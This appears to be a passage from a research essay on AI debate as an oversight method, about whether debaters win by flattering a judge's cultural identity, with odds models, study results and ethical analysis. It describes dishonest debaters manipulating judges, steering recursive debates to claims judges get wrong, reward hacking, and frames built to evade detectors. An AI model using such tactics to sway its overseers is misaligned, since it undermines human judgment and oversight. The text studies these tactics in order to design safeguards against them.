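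On policy questions, it can be good for competition to send people back to their own values. Petersen, Slothuus and Togeby measure the quality of a political opinion by how well it fits the person's deeper values. In a survey experiment, they found that competition between parties helps people choose the side that fits their principles, because it signals which values are at stake.

That is the wrong standard for a judge deciding whether a climate study is sound. Individualism may be a reason to oppose a carbon tax, but not to doubt a temperature record. If both debaters bring up values, they could even mislead the judge into thinking the question is about values. In the formula for a judge's final odds, competing frames can cancel each other's pushes (b) without changing the share of the evidence the judge credits (g). The effect that might remain appears in the HPV experiment, where opposing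 groups moved apart after reading balanced arguments from unnamed experts.

### When each debater can frame or refrain

Suppose a judge starts at even odds and the evidence favours the true answer by 4 to 1. Each debater can add an identity-affirming frame that multiplies the odds of that debater's answer by 6. The table shows the judge's final confidence in the true answer.

| | False side refrains | False side frames |
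|---|---|---|
| **True side refrains** | 80% | 40% |
| **True side frames** | 96% | 80% |

Each debater does better by framing, whatever the other does, so training would push both to do it. The effects of their framing then cancel, and the judge ends up with the 80% confidence that the evidence justifies.

The two sides' frames do not cancel if only the false answer suits the judge's group, because the true side then has no appealing frame to offer. The judge's confidence in the true answer falls to 40% whenever the false side frames. Even a weak frame for the true side, worth 2 to 1, would raise it to 57%, and anything above 1.5 to 1 would win the verdict.

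The debater defending the true answer could also use its turn to expose the frame. If the reply removed a quarter of the frame's push, measured in log-odds, the judge would barely favour the true answer again. If the evidence favoured the true answer by only 2 to 1, the reply would have to remove about 61% of the push. An opponent therefore offers the least protection when the evidence is closely balanced.

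Some frames correct a judge's bias instead of adding one, and a rule against all framing would remove these too. In an earlier example, a judge who discounted only the true side's evidence ended up 46% confident in the true answer. A frame that led the judge to credit that evidence in full would raise this to 80%. The judge already credited the false side's evidence in full, so the false side could not undo the correction with a similar frame and would need one that added a bias.

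A push of 6 to 1 is probably much too large for a typical judge. Liu and colleagues found an 8.6-point shift, which is equivalent to a push of about 1.4 to 1 if the judge starts from an even split. That would lower a judge's confidence from 80% to 74%, and would change the verdict only if the evidence were worth less than 1.4 to 1. However, a few judges may respond much more strongly than the average.

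### What AI debates show about replies

AI debates are well suited to testing whether an opponent can cancel a frame, because two AI persuaders argue opposite sides to the same person. Liu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to such a test, but the researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal while leaving the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent was still answering the original version and could not point out the new jargon or fallacies, so the 8.6-point shift may be larger than the effect in a live debate. For the same reason, the experiment did not test Liu and colleagues' conclusion that presentation can influence judges even when the other side has a chance to respond.

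*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives some evidence of how much an extra reply helps, though it used an AI judge and mathematics problems. In the shorter debates, a second model answered the first, and in the longer ones the first model then had a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, a weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without it. But another turn can supply the information that a judge who struggles with mathematics mostly needs, and more evidence may not help a judge who already understands it and dismisses it out of loyalty.

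The order of speeches could also matter. Liu and colleagues' judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that person spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The judges chose the rewritten side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. An early frame might have more influence than a late one, but the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain some of this. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time and swapped the order in which their arguments appeared, so neither side always came first.

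### Hiding the judge's identity

None of these studies tested a safeguard against identity-affirming framing itself. Researchers have tested some possible safeguards in related settings, and others are only proposals.

The simplest rule is to tell the debaters nothing about the judge, as Carro and colleagues did in their debates about technology. This may not help much, because most comparisons of AI persuaders with and without personal data found little difference, and Liu and colleagues' rewritten speeches worked without being tailored to anyone.

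Debaters may also infer the judge's identity from the judge's questions. In the interactive debates of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, judges could ask clarifying questions after each round. A judge who asks what a climate finding would mean for small businesses gives the debaters a clue. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that when a debate system answers users' questions, debaters may need to gather information from the judge before committing to an answer. This could make the answers more useful, but it would also let both debaters choose whichever answer suits the judge's group. Organisers could ban questions or have another model reword them neutrally. Both ideas are untested, and a ban would make it harder for judges to clear up confusion.

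A debater can also learn what judges in general like without knowing anything about the one judging the debate. Suppose a frame wins 8 extra verdicts in 100 among individualists and loses 8 in 100 among communitarians. A debater that knows each judge's group can use the frame only on individualists and gain 8 verdicts per 100 of them. If it doesn't know the group but 70% of judges are individualists, using the frame on everyone still gains about 3 verdicts per 100. The gain disappears only if the two groups are equally common. Hiding the judge's identity would therefore work better if organisers also recruited a balanced pool of judges.

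### Letting the opponent name the frame

About 30% of the judges who read a rewritten debate in Liu and colleagues' experiment correctly identified the rewritten side. They voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the other judges. The researchers rewrote the true and false sides equally often, so the rewritten side would have won about 50% of the votes if the rewriting had no effect. The judges who noticed the rewriting seem to have discounted it almost completely, which suggests that an opponent could weaken a frame by pointing it out. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and judges who had voted against a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

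A general warning seems to do less. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed conspiracy beliefs with an AI that argued against those beliefs. Among people who learned beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points, and the estimated effect was only 1.8 points smaller than in the standard version (95% interval from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger). Knowing about an attempt to persuade may therefore not stop it from working, although the warning did not necessarily fail, because the AI had good evidence and people were right to be persuaded by it.

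An opponent can be more specific and say, in the debate about the climate study, that the world may well need bold new technology, but that this has nothing to do with whether the study's data are sound. The judge could then agree about the technology without counting that as evidence. Accusing the other debater of flattering the judge's politics would be riskier, since the judge might feel insulted on behalf of their group.

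A dishonest debater could also make a false accusation. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes a similar problem, in which the dishonest debater convinces the judge that the honest one lied. According to the paper, a norm of penalising exposed lies should become more useful as debaters get stronger. But this norm would miss many identity-affirming frames, because the remarks in them can be true.

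### Neutral wording and checklists

Another proposal is for a third model to restate both sides' arguments in neutral words before the judge reads them. *Just the Facts* suggests that this might make an honest debater only slightly less persuasive. An AI that gave people relevant facts and counterarguments, without instructions to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. A version with responses about half as long worked about as well. Only the version told to persuade without relying on evidence or reasoned counterarguments did clearly worse. However, these were conversations with a single AI, and nobody tried to appeal to the person's group, so the results do not show that neutral wording would remove a frame.

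The restating model would also have to separate frames from relevant arguments. A call for new technology is irrelevant to whether a climate study is sound, but relevant to what should be done about the climate. The model might delete a useful argument or use wording that favours one side. Even neutral wording would not remove the cultural meaning that readers supply themselves, as they seem to have done when balanced paragraphs about nanotechnology divided them.

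Liu and colleagues propose asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote. They cite research in which similar procedures made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent. More consistent decisions are not necessarily more accurate, since a checklist could lead judges who share a bias to agree on the wrong answer. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But the researchers did not assign anyone to focus on physical evidence, and the judges who did so may have been better at solving mysteries.

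### Judges with different outlooks

A frame that persuades one group can put off another, so a panel with members from both would be harder to exploit. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue for diverse juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), a theoretical paper that Carro and colleagues discuss. In recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can settle. If the judge makes systematic errors, a dishonest debater can win by steering the debate towards a claim that the judge gets wrong. The judge therefore has to be right about the claims that a dishonest debater would choose, not just about most claims.

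A jury can help if its members make mistakes about different claims, because the majority may still be right about each one, but it does not help if most members share the same bias.

The outcome also depends on how the jury combines its verdicts. Suppose three judges see evidence worth 4 to 1 for the truth. One feels a push of 6 to 1 towards it, and the other two feel an equally strong push away from it. The first judge is 96% confident in the true answer and the others are only 40% confident, so the truth loses the vote by two to one. Averaging the judges' log-odds instead gives odds of about 2.2 to 1 in favour of the truth, or 69%, because the evidence partly offsets the push on the two wrong judges and leaves them less confident than the first. This method works only if judges report their confidence accurately. Carro and colleagues found that human groups did slightly better when votes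 were weighted in proportion to confidence, but had not balanced the groups by political worldview.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels that mixed several models and personas. In panels made of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that was not statistically significant.

In the single-model panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels.

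Several AI judges may make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors in juries of copies of one model, where 1 means that the judges always make the same mistakes. On one test, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. At a correlation of 0.7, seven judges reduce random error only about as much as 1.3 independent judges would. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

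*SLMJury* (2026) similarly found that the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. These studies tested ordinary grading tasks, where group loyalty probably played no part. AI judges assigned different political identities could still share the errors of their underlying models.

### Penalties during training

Developers could also train a detector to penalise identity-affirming remarks. This is only a proposal, and the penalty might have to be severe. In the example with even prior odds, framing raises the judge's confidence in the false answer from 20% to 60%. If that confidence is also the false side's chance of winning, framing adds 0.4 of a win. To deter framing, a detector that caught 30% of frames, the share of Liu and colleagues' judges who spotted the rewritten side, would have to deduct more than 1.3 wins for each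 frame it caught. An honest debater penalised by mistake even once would then lose more than it could gain by winning. Debaters might also learn to write frames that the detector misses.

Training with an opponent has more evidence behind it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that it reduced reward hacking compared with training a single model to please the judge. But the training used mathematics problems, which give a debater little chance to appeal to group loyalty. Carro and colleagues cite two other studies of debate training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that it made judges more accurate, while Wells and colleagues (2026) found that it improved accuracy on mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge.

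Developers could instead change how they score debaters, for example by using each debater's result with the group it persuades less. Suppose, as in the jury example, that one group is 96% confident in the true answer and the other is 40% confident. The debater arguing for the true answer would score 40, and its opponent would score 4, because the first group gives the false answer a 4% chance. A frame that pleased one group and put off the other could then lower a debater's score. This rule is untested, and developers would need to know which groups a question divides.

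## Whether an honest debater may use such framing

A rule against identity-affirming remarks would also restrict honest debaters. Suppose the debater defending the climate study believes that the study is sound and that the judge resists it only because it seems to lead to more regulation. Defenders of such framing stress that a true remark about new technology might be enough to get the study a fair reading, while critics stress that the remark would give the judge no reason to think the study is sound.

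### The case for using the frame

Kahan and colleagues defend affirming frames as a way to improve the conditions in which people weigh evidence. They want a public debate in which no group has to see accepting sound evidence as hostile to its own commitments, so they argue that communicators should show people of every outlook some solutions they find congenial. They assume only that scientists will and should investigate geoengineering, not that it is good policy.

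By this standard, a frame succeeds by weakening the hostile meanings that drive groups apart when they consider the same evidence, not by making more people believe a study. A debater who followed the standard would check whether judges with different values now responded to the study in much the same way, rather than count the votes a remark had won.

However, a frame can narrow the gap between groups while making their judgements less accurate. Suppose a study deserves 80% confidence, and an egalitarian communitarian gives it 80% while a hierarchical individualist gives it 50%. If a frame moves them to 60% and 55%, the gap falls from 30 points to 5, but their average error rises from 15 points to 22.5. The reverse can also happen. If both start at 59% and a frame lifts only the individualist to 80%, the gap grows from 0 to 21 points, although the individualist's judgement has improved and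 the communitarian's is no worse.

After the Zika experiment, Kahan and colleagues took a stricter view of framing. They regard advocacy that ties a new disease to a divisive cause as itself a threat to public health, and they ask people who support the cause to oppose such advocacy too. They accept that public agencies cannot ban it, so they recommend that agencies give people plain information before feelings about the risk have settled. Given what happened with the HPV vaccine, they think it would be reckless for health officials to do nothing.

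This is hard to reconcile with their defence of the geoengineering story, which also tied a scientific finding to a disputed policy. The two positions are consistent only if removing a hostile meaning differs from adding one. Climate science already had a meaning that put off hierarchical individualists, while Zika had very little such meaning. On that reading, an honest debater could use an affirming frame on a question that already divides people, but not on a neutral one, which has no hostile meaning to remove. The distinction is useful but not clear-cut, because the geoengineering story may have removed a hostile meaning for individualists while adding one for communitarians, who rated the study lower after reading the story.

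A second argument for framing is that silence can favour one side. A judge who starts out discounting the true side's evidence will keep doing so if nobody addresses the reason, and a dishonest opponent may make this worse by warning that the finding would lead to tighter limits on industry. If honest debaters never discuss what a finding implies, judges will hear only their opponents' account of it.

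This argument justifies a reply better than it justifies a frame. An honest debater can quote an opponent's threatening remark and explain why it is irrelevant. But if the judge already has the worry and never voices it, the debater has nothing to quote, and an unprompted remark may be the only way to address it.

### The case against

The framing can make a judge's verdict more accurate without giving the judge better reasons for it. A judge who accepts a sound study because it seems friendly to technology might have accepted a flawed one for the same reason. This matters because an honest debater argues for what it believes is true, and it can be mistaken.

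Suppose an honest debater is right on nine questions in ten, and a frame adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the judge sides with it, whether or not it is right. The judge's overall accuracy rises by 8 points because the debater is usually right, but accuracy falls by 10 points on the questions the debater gets wrong. Developers hold debates to catch the errors of systems that are usually right, and the frame makes those errors harder to catch, even though it produces more right answers in the short term.

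Training raises a separate objection. A person might reasonably approve of one honest remark about technology and still object to a training process that rewards thousands of them. The reward depends on the verdict, so it is the same whether a frame helped the judge overcome a bias or pushed the judge towards a falsehood. In the original design, copies of one model argue both sides, so the model can use anything it learns while defending true answers to defend false ones. The model would also learn to work out which group the judge belongs to and what that group likes to hear.

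Developers could allow such remarks without rewarding them, for example by having judges give their training verdicts on transcripts with the remarks removed. The debater would then gain nothing by learning to make them. Nobody has tried this, and it would fail if debaters learned to write frames that the person or model editing the transcripts did not recognise.

### Whether the frame is manipulation

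*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure. Identity-affirming framing looks different under each definition.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, gives an early version of the trickery account. He holds that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is on something that matters less to the choice. A true remark can therefore be manipulative. If the judge was thinking about the study's data and the debater brings up bold new technology, the remark draws the judge's attention to something irrelevant. If the judge was already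 brooding about regulation, the same remark might free the judge to think about the data, and then it would not be manipulative on this account.

Philosophers in this family disagree about whether an influence is manipulative when the speaker considers the reason it supplies a bad one, or when the reason is in fact bad. The first version would be hard to apply to an AI debater, since it requires knowing what the system considers a good reason. The second can be checked by looking at the remark and the question.

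On the pressure account, affirming frames differ from threatening ones. The encyclopedia's examples of manipulation include convincing someone that a choice will bring scorn or rejection from friends. A debater does something close to this by telling a free-market judge that only enemies of industry believe the study. An affirming frame reduces the social penalty for a belief, so it isn't pressure in the same sense. It could become pressure if the debater suggested that everyone who truly values enterprise accepts the study.

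On the third family of accounts, influence is manipulative if it bypasses the judge's conscious reasoning. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Many frames would qualify, since most of the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment failed to spot which side's speeches the researchers had rewritten. But the encyclopedia also points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure seem manipulative even though they are obvious to their targets, so a frame is not acceptable just because it is open.

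A debater might reply that nobody can avoid framing. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, or at least put one of them first, and any description of a climate study will suit some readers better than others. The encyclopedia describes a crowded subway car where passengers cannot help bumping into each other, and one passenger uses the crowding as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The shove is not excused by the fact that some bumping was unavoidable. This comparison counts less against a debater who is trying to counteract an existing influence, but it defeats the defense of one who says only that some frame was inevitable and then picks whichever one wins.

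### Nudges that give reasons

The closest parallel in practical ethics is the debate over nudges, changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. Critics think nudges bypass people's reasoning and so fail to respect their autonomy. The philosopher Neil Levy disagrees, arguing in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that well-designed nudges "present reasons to mechanisms designed to respond to reasons".

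Levy argues that people treat the way someone presents an option as an implicit recommendation, and that following a recommendation can be rational. He discusses an experiment in which lung specialists read about a patient and decided whether to order a scan. When nobody had ordered one, 54% did so. When another doctor had already ordered it, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias because they thought only the clinical facts should count. Levy replies that a qualified colleague's decision is itself evidence about what the patient needs.

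That defence gives little support to a debater. The colleague presumably ordered the scan because it seemed medically useful, so the order carried information. A debater picks the frame it expects to win with, whichever answer it is defending. Levy also accepts that a nudge can undermine autonomy by presenting bad reasons, just as a bad argument can. A remark about technology would be a bad reason if it were offered as support for a study's soundness.

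In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy describes a "nudge to reason", which makes people more responsive to genuine evidence and is closer to what an honest debater needs. In the formula for a judge's final odds, it moves the share of the evidence that the judge credits (g) closer to 1. Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, considers a different technique, in which automatic mental processes, sometimes even biases, steer someone who does not respond to evidence into a true belief. In the formula, this is a push towards an answer (b), and the answer happens to be correct.

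The difference matters when the debater is wrong. If the framing has made the judge more responsive to evidence, the judge is more likely to side with the opponent. If it has pushed the judge toward the debater's answer, the judge is more likely to return the wrong verdict. An honest debater can defend a nudge to reason without claiming to be infallible, but it can defend a push only by assuming that its answer is true, which is the question the debate is meant to settle.

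Even nudges to reason have critics. In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas compares nudging with altering people's brains without their consent. As the title suggests, a defence of nudges may also excuse some of those alterations. Few people would let debate organisers secretly drug judges, even to make them fairer. The comparison suggests that improving a judge's reasoning does not remove the need for consent. Organisers could meet this objection fairly easily by telling judges in advance that debaters may address worries about what a finding implies, and by letting the judges decline.

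Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, grants that nudged people can reason well, but thinks this creates another form of manipulation. A nudge's designer can rely on people's own good reasoning to guide them towards the designer's ends. A debater could do the same to an individualist by choosing true remarks that lead, through sensible steps, to the verdict it is arguing for, and leaving out true remarks that lead elsewhere. An opponent offers some protection, since it has an incentive to supply what the debater left out.

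### Arguing from premises the judge holds

Political philosophers have considered when someone may argue from values they do not share. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), John Rawls calls this kind of argument reasoning from conjecture. The speaker guesses at the audience's basic religious or philosophical doctrines and tries to show that they are compatible with a reasonable view of justice, even if the audience thought otherwise. For example, a secular speaker might tell religious citizens that they can see freedom of conscience as a limit God sets on human liberty.

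Rawls requires conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers must explain what they are trying to do and say that they do not hold the premises they are arguing from. They argue this way to clear up what they take to be a misunderstanding, which may be partly their own. The Stanford encyclopedia describes a stricter view from the political theorist Keith Dowding, who would bar persuaders in an ideal democracy from appealing to reasons they do not accept or emotions they do not share. An AI debater that praised free enterprise to please a judge would break Dowding's rule, and would satisfy Rawls's only if it added that it was speaking from the judge's values and not its own.

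Rawls was writing about principles of justice, where an audience's values can be real reasons for a conclusion. Values are not evidence on a question of fact, so a belief in free markets cannot support a claim about the temperature record. In a debate about a climate study, conjecture could therefore justify saying that someone who values free markets can accept the study without giving up those values, but not that the values are a reason to accept it.

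Two other parts of Rawls's view suggest rules for debaters. He lets citizens bring religious and other doctrines into political debate at any time, provided they also give, in due course, political reasons sufficient to support what they propose. A debate could similarly let a debater mention what a finding implies for the judge's values only if the debater's evidence would be enough without the remark. Rawls also says that giving separate justifications "to particular persons and groups here and there until all are covered" is not public justification. A debater that told individualists about new technology and communitarians about protecting the poor could win over both without giving either a reason that the other would recognise.

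Clayton and Stevens discuss two conditions that the philosopher Wong sets for honest conjecture. Speakers should disclose their actual beliefs and intentions, and they should be open to changing their minds. Wong's example is a 2015 speech by the American senator Bernie Sanders at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders described how his background differed from his audience's, then quoted the New Testament to argue that Christians should regard inequality as a great moral issue.

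Clayton and Stevens accept the conditions but doubt that meeting them will persuade people. A sincere outsider may still seem biased, arrogant, insincere or ignorant of the faith. Disclosure can make this worse, because someone who honestly says that a belief is probably false but would support a certain conclusion if it were true may sound as though they do not take the belief seriously. Clayton and Stevens would mostly leave the task to people who share the audience's faith. Schwartzman defends conjecture against related objections about insincerity, cultural imperialism and the speaker's authority to interpret other people's views.

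An AI debater cannot take that advice, because it has no church, party or hometown, and pretending to have one would be a lie. It could quote a real member of the judge's group who accepts the evidence, as long as it did not present an atypical member as typical. Apart from that, it will always be an outsider in Clayton and Stevens's sense. If they are right about disclosure, honest frames may also be less effective than dishonest ones, because a dishonest debater can skip the admission that makes the speaker sound detached. That would weaken the claim that honest debaters need framing to keep up with dishonest opponents.

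### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be uncomfortable disclosing, the constitution says something has probably gone wrong. The honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so arguing an assigned side or writing a persuasive essay doesn't count as lying.

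The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instruct the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. They permit general political persuasion, but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views.

Both companies wrote these rules mainly for assistants that serve users, whereas a debater has an assigned side and everyone knows it is arguing to win. Anthropic's allowance for arguing a side would cover a debater that defends an answer it believes is false. It would not obviously cover exploiting the judge's loyalties, because the rule against manipulation concerns how a speaker influences someone, not whether the speaker believes the conclusion. In a debate on a political question, OpenAI's rule about targeting would count against giving the debater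 the judge's worldview scores so that it could tailor its frames.

Neither set of rules settles the hard case, where the judge is already biased and the framing might reduce that bias. The same words can rely on a bias to persuade or help reduce it. Written rules are also limited because a debater rewarded only for the verdict during training can learn to break a rule that its developer sincerely holds.

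### Four tests

The arguments above suggest four tests for an identity-affirming frame. No author proposes them as a set.

1. Is the link that the frame implies true?
2. Does the link bear on the question the judge has to answer?
3. Would the frame still work if the debater disclosed why it was using it?
4. Does it bring judges with opposed outlooks closer to the weight that the evidence deserves?

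Truth and relevance correspond to Noggle's ideals for belief and attention, and to Anthropic's requirement that an appeal be accurate and relevant. A reader can usually check both from the transcript. The disclosure test comes from Rawls and Wong. It fits the definition of an honest debater used here, which is one that does not mislead about why its answer is true. Checking disclosure requires an experiment in which some judges read only the frame and others also read an explanation, such as "I mention technology because some readers worry that accepting this study means accepting more regulation."

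Under the last test, the framing succeeds only if opposed judges move towards giving the evidence the right weight. This is stricter than Kahan and colleagues' measure, which was whether the judges moved closer to each other. Researchers can apply the stricter test only to questions with known answers or with evidence whose strength they have fixed in advance.

### Applying the tests

The geoengineering story is false as written, since Skuce showed that it promised cheap, painless technology that does not exist. A debater could truthfully make a more modest remark, such as that emission limits alone may not prevent the harm and that scientists are studying other methods. Neither version bears on whether the climate study is sound. But the modest remark is relevant to the judge's reasoning, because the judge may wrongly assume that anyone who accepts the study must support stricter limits.

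Disclosure would probably not weaken the modest remark much, since a judge who learns that it is a correction can still see that it is right. It could weaken the rosy story much more, because that story relied on hopeful pictures and an attack on regulation. These are guesses, because every reader in the experiment saw the story without an explanation. The result of the last test is unknown because the article had no agreed correct rating.

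Describing the HPV vaccine as cancer prevention does better. The virus is the main cause of cervical cancer, and vaccinated women are much less likely to develop the disease, so the description is true and bears directly on whether the vaccine is worth having. But participants in Kahan and colleagues' experiment also had to judge whether the vaccine has dangerous side effects or changes teenagers' sexual behaviour, and its effect on cancer doesn't help answer either question. A debater who answered every question about side effects by returning to cancer would be using a true and important fact to avoid the subject.

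Emphasis can also turn into concealment. A debater arguing for the HPV vaccine may put cancer prevention first, but it cannot honestly hide that the virus spreads through sex. Doctors give the vaccine at 11 or 12 to protect children before they are exposed, and a judge who did not know how the virus spreads might find that age suspicious. If the debater mentions both facts and explains why it put cancer first, the framing should remain almost as persuasive, because preventing cancer is still a good reason to want the vaccine.

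It is less certain whether the emphasis brings opposed groups closer to the evidence. In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, the argument for the vaccine already mentioned cancer, yet the two groups moved apart after reading it alongside the argument against the vaccine. Because the opposing argument focused on sex and side effects, the experiment does not show how people respond to a message about cancer alone. But it suggests that a true and relevant frame may not bring groups closer to the evidence once an opponent has supplied a hostile one.

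The two Zika stories are harder to classify than they seem. Each drew a partly true link that had some bearing on how likely the virus was to spread in the United States. The immigration story went much further, blaming illegal immigrants for problems unrelated to the virus. Both stories named the campaign group behind the message, so readers could see its political purpose, but they still responded along cultural lines.

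Both stories do badly on the last test, because neither helped people of different outlooks reach the level of concern that Zika deserved, whatever that level was. Each left the group whose outlook it threatened less concerned than the plain health story did, and readers of either story did slightly worse on factual questions about the virus.

| Frame | True? | Relevant? | Survives disclosure? | Brings both groups closer to the evidence? |
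|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering story as written | No | No | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Modest remark about technology | Yes | Only as a correction | Probably | Untested |
| HPV vaccine as cancer prevention | Yes | For benefits, not side effects | Probably | Uncertain |
| Zika and global warming | Partly | For the spread of the virus | Largely open already | Probably not |
| Zika and illegal immigration | Partly, with much unrelated blame | For the spread of the virus | Largely open already | Probably not |

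### Where the tests disagree

The modest remark about technology gives no information about the study's quality, but it might lead a judge to weigh the study more fairly. The story about Zika and global warming was connected to its subject and its politics were plain, but it left readers more divided. Someone who cared only about relevance would ban the remark and allow much of the story, while someone who cared only about the effect on judges would probably do the opposite.

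The disclosure test can wrongly pass a frame or wrongly fail one. The Zika stories show that an appeal to group loyalty can distort people's judgment even when it is made openly, just as peer pressure works on people who recognize it. A frame that fails when disclosed may also have been helping the judge. If a debater tells an individualist judge that individualists tend to discount climate evidence, the judge may take offence and discount it further, even though the remark about technology on its own would have led to a fairer reading.

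Truth should take priority over the other tests. Even if a false frame improved verdicts, it would make judges dependent on being misled, and an opponent who exposed it would damage the case for the true answer. An irrelevant frame is more forgivable, provided the debater says openly that it is not evidence for its answer, because the main complaint against such a frame is that it can be mistaken for a reason to believe the answer. The effect on judges is the best guide to which kinds of remark the rules should allow, but debaters cannot measure it during a debate, so the people who design the debates should apply that test.

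A debater can come close to satisfying all four by separating the finding from the policy without praising any policy. It could say that the study contains no recommendations, and that people who accept it still disagree about regulation, nuclear power and geoengineering. This statement is true, it corrects the inference that makes the study threatening, and its purpose is plain. The debater can also use the same words for every judge, so it has no reason to learn their politics. The statement might be weaker than an affirming frame, since it would reassure a hierarchical individualist but give them nothing to be pleased about. None of Kahan and colleagues' experiments included such a statement, and it would make a useful extra version in an experiment with scripted debates.
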